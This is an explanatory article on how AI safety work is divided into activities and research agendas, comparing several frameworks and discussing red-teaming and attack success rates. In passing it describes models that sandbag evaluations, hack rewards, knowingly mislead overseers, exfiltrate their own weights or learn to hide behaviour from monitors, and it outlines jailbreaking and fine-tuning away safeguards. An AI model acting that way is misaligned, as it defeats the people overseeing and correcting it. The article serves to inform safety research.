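# How AI safety work is organised into subfields and research agendas

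## What are the main kinds of AI safety work?

AI safety is the field of research and practice that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm, whether by accident or through deliberate misuse. The field is young and its boundaries are unclear. When the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University wanted to count AI safety papers, it found no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading research repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs, so it had to write its own definition. Its definition covers research that helps AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions, and ETO asks readers to treat the resulting counts as estimates.

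Much of the practical work within that definition consists of red-teaming, adversarial testing, detection, safety training, risk-capability analysis and certification. All six deal with AI models and the products companies build around them.

### Models and systems

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Engineers set up a network of simple connected units rather than writing the model's behaviour line by line, and a training process adjusts the strength of each connection until the outputs improve. These strengths are the model's weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.

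The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes it for use. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and reinforcement learning rewards the outputs developers want and penalises the others.

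A system is one or more models plus everything that makes them usable, such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful text. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. Deployment means putting a system into operational use, either inside the company that made it or among the public. Some developers also publish a model's weights, which lets anyone download the model, alter it and run it without the developer's filters.

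A capability is something a model can do and how well it does it under given conditions. A propensity is how often the model does that thing when it could. A model that can write malicious software but declines nearly every request for it has the capability but a low propensity. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a system, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its output. In its guide to the European Union's rules for advanced models, CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown, adds the model's affordances as another source of risk. Affordances are features of the setting in which the model runs, such as how closely people oversee it.

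### The six activities

| Activity | Question it answers | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | How could someone make this system fail or cause harm? | A model or system, and people or programs set to attack it | Documented failures and how they came about |
| Adversarial testing | How often does the system fail under conditions chosen to make it fail? | Hostile inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs | A failure rate |
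| Detection | Is something harmful happening, or has it happened already? | Requests, outputs, activity logs, content found online | Alerts, blocked requests, incident records |
| Safety training | How can the model become less able or less inclined to cause harm? | Training data and examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour | A model with different weights |
| Risk-capability analysis | What dangerous things can the model do, and how much harm is likely to follow? | Threat models, test results, incident records | An estimate of risk to compare with a limit |
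| Certification | Does the system, process or person meet a stated standard? | The standard and evidence about the thing in question | A certificate, or a refusal to grant one |

Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, on behalf of people who want to know its weaknesses. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where a red team imitates a realistic attacker. AI red teams are more varied. *Reality Check* (2025) describes expert teams, automated teams, and members of the public with no training in attack methods, who may run into failures that specialists would not think to look for. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that there is no consensus on the practice's scope or structure, or on how to judge it.

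Adversarial testing is the wider term. It covers any test that uses inputs or conditions chosen to make a system fail, so red-teaming is one form of it. The table describes its measured, repeatable form, which usually ends in an attack success rate:

attack success rate = inputs that produced a failure ÷ all inputs tried

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) treats the share of hostile prompts that get a harmful answer as the standard metric. If 40 of 1,000 prompts get one, the rate is 4%. Software can do most of the work. Google DeepMind had one language model write test questions for another and used an automated scorer to pick out the harmful answers. This method found roughly 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. The example comes from *What is red teaming?*, a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The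 brief treats adversarial testing as one approach to red-teaming, rather than the reverse.

Detection means recognising AI-made content, or harmful requests, outputs or behaviour, without changing the model itself. It can happen while a system is in use or afterwards. Examples include a filter that checks each message before the model answers it and a tool that checks a picture for a hidden watermark.

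Safety training changes the model's weights. Developers can remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training, or fine-tune the finished model on examples of good conduct. They can also use adversarial training, in which they construct inputs that make the model fail and then train it to handle them. Removing knowledge is meant to reduce the model's capability to do harm, whereas refusal training targets its propensity, or how it tends to behave. The difference matters a lot when the weights are public, because other people can then retrain the model to stop refusing.

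Risk-capability analysis combines a measurement of what a model can do with a judgement of how likely harm is and how bad it would be. The measurement depends on elicitation, which the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) defines as technical work to bring out the full range of a model's abilities and tendencies. Careful elicitation is necessary partly because some models sandbag, meaning they perform below their real ability when they are being evaluated. The judgement is based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm, by what route and with what resources.

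Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a system, process or person meets a stated standard. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, distinguishes it from testing, which only determines some characteristic of a product. For example, a laboratory can report a 4% attack success rate without saying whether 4% is acceptable, but a certifier needs a requirement to compare that rate with. ISO describes accreditation as an independent body's formal recognition of the certifier.

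### One suspicion, followed through all six

Suppose a developer has trained a new model, and its engineers notice that it is unusually good with software flaws. They suspect it could help an unskilled person break into a company's network. This worry is current. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that Anthropic has reported that its model was misused for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025, and that some developers' evaluations no longer rule out a "high" level of cyber risk.

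The analysts start with a threat model of one person who has no training, a modest budget and the public version of the product. Then they list what stops such a person today. The red team needs this list because testers without it tend to collect text that sounds alarming, and a page of hacking talk may remove none of the obstacles that a novice faces. Anthropic worked in this order when it tested its models for biological risks in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum, domain experts defined the threats, the barriers to doing harm and the tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability before specialists probed the model.

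The red team now tries the model in two conditions, with its safeguards and without them. Microsoft did something similar before it released Bing Chat, its first product built on GPT-4. More than 20 experts tested the raw model, and later more than 50 tested the application with its safeguards in place, in weekly rounds. The second group started from the first group's list of risks and still found new ones. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's red team argues for attacking whole systems rather than relying on model-level benchmarks, because a bare model and a finished product can fail in different ways.

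The red team passes on a set of documented failures, and the people who run adversarial tests turn each one into many variations. At Microsoft, the red team's examples became seeds for larger measurement datasets. Without this step, the developer in our case has only a dozen documented failures. It can patch those, but it won't know whether a thirteenth attempt would work. The testers also have to pass on how they tested. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) shows that the ranking of models by fairness can become nearly arbitrary depending on which red-teaming method the evaluators pick. That experiment concerned discrimination, but there is little reason to expect cyber tests to avoid the same problem.

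Back with the analysts, the results have to answer the original question about unskilled people, and a failure rate cannot do that alone. The direct method is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who have only a baseline such as ordinary internet access. Say that 60 novices attempt a break-in on a practice network with a search engine, and 3 succeed. Another 60 have the model as well, and 15 succeed. The uplift is 25% minus 5%, or 20 percentage points. A crude estimate of the yearly harm then looks like this:

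extra harm ≈ people who try × share who get past the safeguards × uplift × harm per break-in

Only the uplift comes from the experiment. The number of people who try is close to a guess, and it may grow as word spreads that the model helps. The formula still shows why the testers need to tell the analysts exactly which version of the model they tested. If the novices used a version that refuses most requests, the measured uplift already reflects the safeguards. Multiplying by the share of people who get past them then counts the safeguards twice, which makes the estimate too low.

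They compare the estimate with a limit. According to CSET, developers under the EU Code choose their own risk tiers but must define them beforehand, so that they cannot loosen the tiers when a release date approaches. In our case the estimate is over the limit, so the problem goes to the safety trainers.

Trainers need the threat model as well as the verdict "unsafe". Professional defenders ask many of the same questions as intruders, and trainers can tell only from the threat model which kinds of help would make the difference for a novice intruder. Without it, they will probably teach the model to refuse anything that mentions hacking, which drives away the defenders and may leave the real problem unsolved. But if trainers receive every test prompt, the model may learn those specific prompts, and the next round of testing will show an improvement that does not carry over to new ones. The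 *Code of Practice for GPAI* lists keeping test data out of training as one mark of a sound evaluation.

Retesting shows that the trained model still complies with some disguised requests. The detection team should get a list of these requests, because its filters are most useful where the training is weak. If the team builds the filters from the same obvious examples the trainers used, they will tend to fail on the same requests as the model and add little protection. Detection can also use information the model lacks, such as patterns across many conversations or accounts. None of this helps if the developer plans to publish the weights, so the detection team also needs to know the release plan.

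Suppose next that a hospital wants outside assurance before it buys the product. A certifier would need a standard to apply, the test results, and ideally a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case cannot serve as the certificate because the developer writes it. The certifier would also have to know which version the evidence covers, because if the developer updates the model every few weeks without telling anyone, the hospital will have a certificate for a version it no longer uses.

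If someone uses a released model to break into a company and detection finds the conversations, the record should go back to the analysts who estimated the risk before release, since they had to guess who would try and what would get through. Companies that sign the EU Code commit to part of this handover. They report a serious cybersecurity breach to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes a root cause analysis, which covers the inputs the attacker used and any safeguards that failed. If a developer keeps these records in a separate security department, it will continue to base release decisions on estimates made before the product was public.

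### What the list leaves out

The list of six activities is convenient but incomplete. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, spans several of them: a technique that shows why a model produced an answer could help an evaluator spot sandbagging or give a detector a new signal to watch. The theory of agents, which asks in mathematical terms how a goal-directed system should reason and decide, mostly falls outside the list because it need not involve any existing model. Many accounts also exclude policy research. Casper and Mindermann leave it out, and it usually falls outside ETO's definition because it targets the incentives of other actors. Helping companies repair their software faster would also be a remedy in our network case, but none of the six activities covers it. Casper and Mindermann put that under "societal resilience", which they promoted to a main heading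 in 2026.

A research agenda is a published list of problems that a group thinks people should work on, with the group's reasons and usually an order of priority. A taxonomy sorts work into kinds and need not recommend any of it. For example, the *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, sorts the tests that developers run before release, which currently differ in method, purpose and terminology. A subfield is a body of work with its own methods, people and places of publication. Red-teaming can be an entry in a taxonomy and a priority in an agenda whether or not the people who do it form a subfield.

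The definition of "alignment" also varies between documents. Casper and Mindermann use the word for what developers do when they create or modify an AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, while Bengio and colleagues define it as a propensity of the model itself. Casper and Mindermann contributed to both documents.

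## How do research agendas divide the field?

Researchers have been publishing lists of AI safety problems for about a decade and have sorted them in different ways. Three early divisions, from 2016, 2018 and 2021, supplied much of the vocabulary people still use. The main current agendas sort by the stage at which a defence acts, by technique, by where the risk comes from, or by the steps of ordinary risk management. The choice has practical effects because an activity with its own heading is probably easier to notice, teach and fund than one split across several.

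### Three early divisions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei and colleagues, deals with accidents in machine learning. By an accident they mean a case in which the designers had some task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system they built for it produced harmful results that they did not expect. As *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) points out, the 2016 paper sorts its problems by where in the design process things went wrong. The running example is a household cleaning robot, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the five problems as follows:

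- Negative side effects. The robot does its job but breaks something that nobody told it to protect, such as a vase.
- Reward hacking. The robot finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted.
- Scalable oversight. People can check only a small part of what the robot does, so it has to learn from rare feedback.
- Safe exploration. A robot that learns by trial and error must avoid the errors that do serious damage.
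- Robustness to distributional change. The robot meets conditions that differ from those in its training.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines accidents as harm that nobody intended, so its list of problems excludes misuse, such as a burglar using the robot to get into a house. It also frames the problems from the designer's point of view, which limits its scope. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* matched three of the problems with a real case each and looked for features of the cases that the existing frameworks did not cover well.

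In 2018 Ortega and Maini, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, divided the field into specification, robustness and assurance problems. Specification problems are gaps between the goal people intended and the behaviour that optimisation produces. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robotic vacuum cleaner that might puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever because it is rewarded for collecting dirt. Robustness problems occur when a disturbance makes the system behave unsafely. Assurance problems concern understanding and controlling a system, for example whether people can interpret its decisions and switch it off.

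The vase is an example of a side effect in the 2016 list but of a robustness failure in the 2018 one, because the vacuum has never encountered such an object and does not treat it as fragile. Assurance was a useful addition because interpretability and much of detection fit under it. But all three headings still describe the relation between a system and the people who design or run it. They barely cover who should get access to the system or what happens to everyone else.

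*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, 2021) divides machine learning (ML) safety into four areas: robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering the system) and systemic safety (reducing the hazards of deployment). *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) finds this list broader than the one from 2016, mainly because it includes monitoring and systemic effects. Attacks by people with bad intentions now fall under two areas, since robustness covers attacks on the model and systemic safety covers the use of AI to attack other things, such as computer networks.

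The headings in the 2021 list cover withstanding, identifying, steering and reducing hazards. None covers judging whether the remaining risk is tolerable, or certifying that it is.

### By stage of defence

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts research by the stage at which it protects people. Its first edition (2025), which drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and about a dozen earlier frameworks, has three areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers building the system, and follows a standard safety engineering sequence of specifying what the system should do, designing it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Control covers monitoring the system once it is running and intervening where necessary. The underlying idea is defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection so that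 a failure in one does not lead straight to harm.

The border between development and control depends on what one counts as the system. The 2025 text gives the example of a separate filter that blocks questions about biological weapons. The filter counts as control if the system is the language model alone, but as part of development if the system is the whole product. Casper and Mindermann, who led the writing of the 2026 edition with Oskar Galeev, say that nearly all of the most advanced systems use monitoring and intervention tools, so this ambiguity affects ordinary products.

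The 2025 edition treated research on monitoring the wider AI ecosystem and on societal resilience as the last two parts of control. The 2026 edition makes them the core of a fourth area, societal resilience. The stated reason is that incidents of misuse and malfunction kept growing, which showed that efforts to prevent harm were not enough. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models, whose weights are published, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models, and nobody can recall weights after they are published. They also report that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities discovered in some critical software by over 1,000%. Those vulnerabilities need to be repaired however well the models' developers safeguard their own products.

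The change also has a conceptual reason, which the text leaves unstated. Its glossary defines control as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed, often in a feedback loop. This assumes that whoever exercises control operates the system. But a hospital can patch its network without operating the AI system that found the hole, and a company can screen orders for synthetic DNA without operating an AI system.

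The incident record supports the fourth area only indirectly. Casper and Mindermann also write that established methods could likely have prevented some of the recent incidents, and that market incentives alone did not get companies to use them. This supports making companies apply existing precautions at least as much as it supports new research on resilience. It favours a separate area mainly if some developers will keep skipping those precautions, which seems reasonable to expect.

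The new edition also reorganised risk assessment. It combined two sections from 2025, one on audits and benchmarks and one on dangerous-capability tests, into a single section on system evaluations. Metrology, the science of measurement, no longer has its own section. The 2025 edition reported that measurements of AI risk generally lacked standardisation, repeatability and precision, and the 2026 edition still reports consistent gaps between what benchmarks suggest AI agents can do and what they do reliably in real tasks.

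Sorting by stage helps a reader see which layer of protection is thin, but it makes a single threat harder to follow across stages. For biological weapons, uplift studies are in the first area, filters for training data are in the second, and the screening of DNA orders is in the fourth. Casper and Mindermann address this by adding a second index for policymakers, which regroups the same priorities under cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. A reader with a particular harm in mind will probably find the index a better starting point.

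### By technique

The Shallow Review is a yearly survey of technical AI safety research, based on publications. The 2025 edition covers the twelve months to the end of November and sorts the work into about 70 research agendas. The survey's *Methodology* page defines an agenda loosely, as its members may have similar methods or aims, or just share leaders and collaborators. The main division is between black-box work, which studies or changes a model through its behaviour, and white-box work, which looks at what goes on inside it. The previous year's main division was between control and understanding.

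The compilers do not apply the principle strictly. Evaluations have their own top-level section because there are so many of them. Other sections cover the AI companies and research that starts from many interacting agents. A piece of work can also appear in more than one place.

Before settling on these categories, the compilers had an AI system revise the taxonomy to fit the papers, and they tried automated clustering, which groups documents by similarity. Neither worked very well, so the categories rest on the compilers' judgement, and they expect to change them again in coming years. The poor results are only weak evidence that the field has no natural divisions, since the clustering may have been done badly.

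Dividing the field by technique helps researchers who want to learn a method or find others who use it. But it groups people who use the same tools even when they worry about different harms, so the headings don't show what the work is for. For example, the review has an entry for unlearning, a family of methods that try to make a trained model lose specific knowledge. The entry helps people who develop these methods, but a regulator can't tell from it which danger the work has reduced.

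Starting from publications means missing important problems on which nobody has published. The compilers concede that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone can already write a paper about. They also concentrate on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which roughly means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people can. They leave out misuse, policy, resilience, standards and certification.

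Anthropic's 2025 recommended research directions are closer to this kind of list than to the Singapore areas, because they name technical problems for researchers to take up. They list capability evaluation and alignment evaluation under separate headings, whereas the Singapore text covers both in one section. Casper and Mindermann also cite Anthropic's list on how models develop personas, and place that question under training data, although it doesn't clearly belong to any stage of defence.

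### By source of risk

Google DeepMind's current approach begins with the question of who, if anyone, means harm. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, distinguish four areas:

- Misuse. A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. A hacker might use it to attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment. The system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. It might give confident answers that satisfy the people checking it, although it "knows" that the answers are wrong.
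- Mistakes. The system causes harm without realising it. An agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks. The harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing the behaviour of any one of them would not have prevented it.

The division is meant to group harms that should respond to similar countermeasures. A developer can counter a malicious user by training the model to refuse, monitoring requests and restricting access. To counter a misaligned model, the developer first tries to train it not to pursue bad goals. In case that fails, the developer also uses methods from computer security and treats the model as an untrusted insider. Unlike the Singapore areas, this scheme makes it clear whom each measure is supposed to stop.

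Shah and colleagues then set aside two of the four areas, mistakes and structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, to make severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Structural risks often need new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply alone. Both exclusions are sensible in one company's technical plan for severe harms, though they would be serious gaps in a map of the whole field, which Shah and colleagues do not claim to offer. They write that the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and illustrate the overlap with a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights.

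The distinction between misalignment and mistakes is the hardest to apply. A wrong answer counts as misalignment if the model knew better and as a mistake if it did not, which can be very difficult to establish. Shah and colleagues use a broad notion of knowing that includes even an "instinctive" bias the model has learned. Casper and Mindermann note that scientists still largely do not understand what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have. Investigators may therefore have to classify an incident long before they can find out what the model "knew".

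The *International AI Safety Report 2026* avoids this by using coarser categories. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and counts both unreliable systems and loss of control as malfunctions. The report summarises the evidence, and the Singapore Consensus is meant to complement it by focusing on research agendas.

Another difficulty is that a solution in one area can worsen problems in another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI and aligned AGI in the wrong hands both carry a substantial risk of catastrophe. A system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to do serious harm. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid this side effect, but that many current techniques and their foreseeable improvements plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic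 misuse. If they are right, a team that works only on misalignment could succeed in reducing it while the total risk goes up. They see robustness, control methods and especially good governance as ways to limit misuse.

How far this objection applies to DeepMind's scheme depends on whose intentions define misalignment. Shah and colleagues use the developer's intentions, so a model that refuses to help a criminal is behaving as it should. On that definition, better alignment could reduce misuse. This reply to the objection is much weaker for open-weight models, because anyone who retrains the model becomes, in effect, its developer.

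### By step of risk management

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the general outline of ISO 31000, an international standard for managing risk in any organisation. The paper, which comes mainly from the University of Oxford, divides risk management into five steps. Planning sets the scope of the exercise and the criteria for acceptable risk. Identification finds the sources of risk and the events that could follow from them. Analysis estimates the consequences and their likelihood, and evaluation compares the result with the criteria. Mitigation then reduces the risk until it is acceptable.

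The Oxford scheme uses "evaluation" to mean deciding whether a risk is acceptable, which can mislead readers who come from AI research. The "dangerous capability evaluations" of Shah and colleagues are tests, and so is most of what the Singapore text covers under "system evaluations". The Oxford scheme places tests one step earlier, under analysis. Two people who agree that a company needs better evaluation may therefore be asking for different things.

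Ziosi and colleagues also classify each open problem by whether researchers lack a scientific or technical consensus, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or people seem to agree on what to do but implementation falls short. The paper also names the actors best placed to respond, such as developers, regulators, standards bodies or outside evaluators. These labels may be more useful than the five steps because they point to different remedies. A lack of consensus calls for research, but more research will not help much when a company neglects an agreed practice. That company probably needs rules or pressure.

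This approach shows decisions and responsibilities that a list of techniques leaves out. It also shows where AI companies are trying to solve problems that other industries have dealt with for decades. To keep the scope manageable, however, Ziosi and colleagues omit monitoring and review, recording and reporting, and communication, which most risk management standards include alongside all the other steps. This is a considerable omission for AI in particular, because people often discover a model's unexpected abilities only after its release.

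Ziosi and colleagues define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. They take this definition from a safety guide, ISO/IEC Guide 51, and prefer it to the broader one in ISO 31000, where risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and can include opportunities. They therefore exclude measures that only move a risk to someone else, as insurance typically does. They also warn against reading much into the number of problems under each step, because a short list may mean that nobody yet understands the area well enough to say what its problems are.

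Stephen Casper, a lead writer of the Singapore text, also co-wrote the Oxford paper, and several other people contributed to both, so the differences between the two do not come from rival groups. The Singapore areas suit someone deciding which research to fund, while the Oxford steps suit an organisation deciding what to do about a particular system.

### Where the six activities end up

None of these agendas uses the six activities as its main headings. The table shows where each activity fits in each agenda. The Oxford column follows the Oxford paper's definitions of the five steps.

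| Activity | By stage of defence (Singapore, 2026) | By technique (Shallow Review, 2025) | By source of risk (Google DeepMind, 2025) | By step of risk management (Oxford, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Development, under verification (2.3.1) | Its own entry among the evaluations | A test of whether safeguards are sufficient | Analysis |
| Adversarial testing | Split between 1.1, 2.2.4 and 2.3.1 | No entry of its own | Not separated from red-teaming | Analysis |
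| Detection | Split between one system (3.1) and the wider ecosystem (4.1) | Split between black-box and white-box work | Split between watching users and watching the model | Mitigation, but routine monitoring is missing |
| Safety training | Development, in several parts of 2.2 | Split between many entries, most of them black-box | Split between misuse and misalignment | Mitigation, at the level of data and model |
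| Risk-capability analysis | Risk assessment (1.1, 1.3 and 1.4) | Capability tests only; wider misuse risk is out of scope | Mainly under misuse | Split between identification, analysis and evaluation |
| Certification | One mention (1.5) | Missing | Missing; the developer's safety case comes closest | No step of its own; auditors and standards bodies appear as actors |

Adversarial testing is the clearest example of one kind of work appearing under several headings. Casper and Mindermann treat it as a way to measure risk in section 1.1, as something developers must defend against in 2.2.4, and as a way to verify a system in 2.3.1. All three sections cite the same competition, whose participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in commercial use. Section 1.1 cites it as evidence that people often discover weaknesses after release, 2.2.4 to show how hard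 it is to build safeguards that last, and 2.3.1 as an example of manual attack methods.

The division of detection work seems more natural, at least at first. Section 3.1 covers monitoring a single system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning and internal activity. Section 4.1 covers what is outside the system, such as AI-made content, models that circulate online and how people use them. Watermarks clearly belong in 4.1, because someone may check a picture long after it has left the system that made it. User monitoring is harder to place. It is in 4.1, but the company that runs the system does it, and may well use the same conversation logs that feed the filters in 3.1. Anthropic's response to the automated cyberattacks of 2025 appears in 4.1 as an example of user monitoring and again in 4.2 as an example of incident response.

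DeepMind divides the work differently, separating monitoring users for attempts to get at a dangerous capability from monitoring the model itself for signs that it is working against its developer. Shah and colleagues caution that if the developer also trains the model on the verdicts from the second kind of monitoring, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour rather than give it up. The Singapore text contains a similar warning about monitoring a model's written reasoning, so both schemes connect detection with training, although their headings separate the two.

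Certification hardly appears anywhere. Casper and Mindermann mention certification schemes in a single sentence, as one of the things that independent testing and assurance providers can help to produce. The corresponding section of the 2025 edition has no such sentence. Most of section 1.5 is about access, including how outsiders could test a model without seeing its weights and without the developer learning exactly which tests they run. A certifier would need answers to such questions, but the section doesn't cover what a certificate should assert about a system or how long it should remain valid. This is partly because the Singapore Consensus and the Shallow Review cover only technical research, and certification depends as much on institutions as on techniques.

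### One experiment, seven classifications

Suppose a team downloads an open-weight model that declines to help with biological weapons and retrains it for several hundred steps on harmful examples. The team then checks whether the model still declines and whether it can now give useful help.

Casper and Mindermann describe work by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's pre-training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the dangerous material through fine-tuning as models that relied on post-training safeguards. Unlearning has been less effective, and even the best methods designed to resist tampering have withstood only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning.

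The experiment barely fits the 2016 list, because the person retraining the model intends the harm. In the 2018 division, it is a robustness problem if retraining counts as a disturbance to the system, which stretches the term a little. It fits easily under robustness in the 2021 list, where that heading includes resilience to adversaries.

The experiment fits in section 2.2.5 of the Singapore text, on building safer open-weight models. It would fit equally well in section 1.1, which describes tests on models with small changes to their internal weights as a way to estimate the worst that a model could do. The placement affects who is likely to read the result. Trainers reading 2.2.5 would learn which kind of safeguard to improve, and analysts reading 1.1 would learn how dangerous it would be to publish the weights. Both groups need the result, as do people working on resilience, who have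 to prepare for models whose safeguards have failed.

The Shallow Review has separate entries for unlearning, red-teaming and reducing harm from open weights, and the experiment could go under any of them. This is in some tension with the survey's stated scope, which excludes misuse, because deliberately stripping a model's safeguards to build a weapon is a clear case of misuse.

In Shah and colleagues' framework, the experiment falls under misuse, as a test of whether the safeguards are sufficient. It also shows a limit of their approach, since monitoring requests and restricting access to approved users work only while the developer hosts the model.

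Suppose instead that a hospital retrains the same model on its own records, with no bad intent, and the safeguards weaken as a side effect. A well-meaning nurse later gets dangerous advice that the model does not identify as dangerous. In DeepMind's terms this harm is a mistake, and mistakes are out of scope. Yet nearly the same measurement would have revealed the problem, by retraining the model and checking which safeguards remain.

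The Oxford scheme puts different parts of the experiment in different categories. Running the test is analysis, and deciding whether to publish the weights in light of the result is evaluation. Choosing filtered data over unlearning means mitigating at the data level rather than the model level. The scheme also sorts open problems by type, and the experiment involves two types. Casper and Mindermann report that tests with malicious fine-tuning are uncommon in practice, which looks like a failure of implementation. They also report that it remains unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour when people can tamper with it, which is a lack of scientific consensus. A standards body that wanted to make the test compulsory would need at least a provisional answer to the second problem before it could do much about the first.

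## Are red-teaming and adversarial testing the same work?

Red-teaming and adversarial testing both involve searching for inputs that make a system fail, and many researchers use the terms interchangeably. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, put red-teaming, adversarial testing and jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse) under one label. But a red team usually works for someone who owns a system and can repair it, whereas research on attacks often starts from a public list of harmful requests and ends with a success rate.

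### Three origins

The idea of playing one's own opponent is centuries old, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces it to warfare and religious life. By the 1960s, the US military used "red team" for people who acted as the Soviet Union against a blue team that represented the United States. The practice later spread to computer security. In a 1997 US Department of Defense exercise, for example, the National Security Agency acted as the red team in mock cyberattacks.

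Security specialists distinguish red teaming from penetration testing, in which the defenders know that someone is trying to break into their system. A red team gives no warning, so the exercise also tests whether anyone notices the intruder. Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning against treating a red-team exercise as an audit, because people who see it that way may share less about their weaknesses.

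Machine-learning researchers came to the subject separately. Around 2013 they showed that altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. They called these inputs adversarial examples. Much of the later work was mathematical. Researchers set a limit on how much the attacker could change, measured how often the classifier erred, and looked for training methods that reduced the errors.

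A third practice developed as companies began asking people to probe language models before release. Feffer and colleagues studied six of these exercises, which either tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic or took place at the hacker conference DEF CON. The testers were experts in fields such as national security and health care, crowdworkers, conference visitors, or other language models. The term "red teaming" spread quickly. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, few people in AI without a military or security background knew it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

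| | Security red team | Research on adversarial examples | Probing before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Reaching an agreed target and showing the defenders how | More errors within fixed limits on the attacker, or a defence that reduces them | An output the developer considers harmful |
| Who does it | Security staff or hired specialists | University and company researchers | Subject experts, crowdworkers or other models |
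| Where the results go | A private report to the organisation | Research papers, often with code | Internal reports, with a selection made public |

The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour from only three of the six exercises, and released the full set, 38,961 attacks, from only one. Someone who reads only research papers will therefore learn a lot about attack methods but rather little about what companies found in their own products or how they fixed it.

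### From threat model to retest

Suppose a bank wants to test an AI assistant that can look up customers' accounts. A complete exercise has roughly six steps. Most of the details below come from Feffer and colleagues' proposed list of questions for planning one.

1. Threat model. The bank decides whom it is worried about, such as a customer who wants to see someone else's balance. It also decides how much risk it would accept and why this weakness matters more than others.
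2. Access. The testers may get the public chat window, a version without safeguards, or the model's weights. Their time, money and computing power should resemble those of the attacker in the threat model.
3. Search. People or programs try to make the assistant fail. Short deadlines can distort this step. In one of the six exercises, some testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.
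4. Judging. Someone decides which results are real failures. A leaked balance is easy to recognise, but unfair advice about a loan is not.
5. Report. The team records what failed, in which version and under what conditions. The bank decides who may read the report and when.
6. Repair and retest. A named person takes charge of the repair. The testers then try new attacks as well as the old ones.

Automated attack research usually covers access, search and judging, and leaves repair to the developer, who may have had no part in the study. A typical study needs a set of harmful requests, a method of altering them, a target model and a judge, which is a person or program that decides whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues complain that many researchers choose these ingredients based on a vague idea of "safety", without saying what they want to measure. That leaves the threat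 model incomplete.

This division of labour is reasonable, since many red teams can use one good search method. But a study of a model on its own does not test the bank's account database, the permissions around it or the staff who would have to respond.

### What an attack success rate measures

Because the attack success rate is a share of all tries, it depends on what counts as one try. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then

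chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten attempts will succeed at least once about 10% of the time. The chance rises to about 63% with 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63) and 98% with 392, a number from a study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine. So the same model's measured attack success rate could be 1%, 63% or 98%, depending on how many attempts the study allows.

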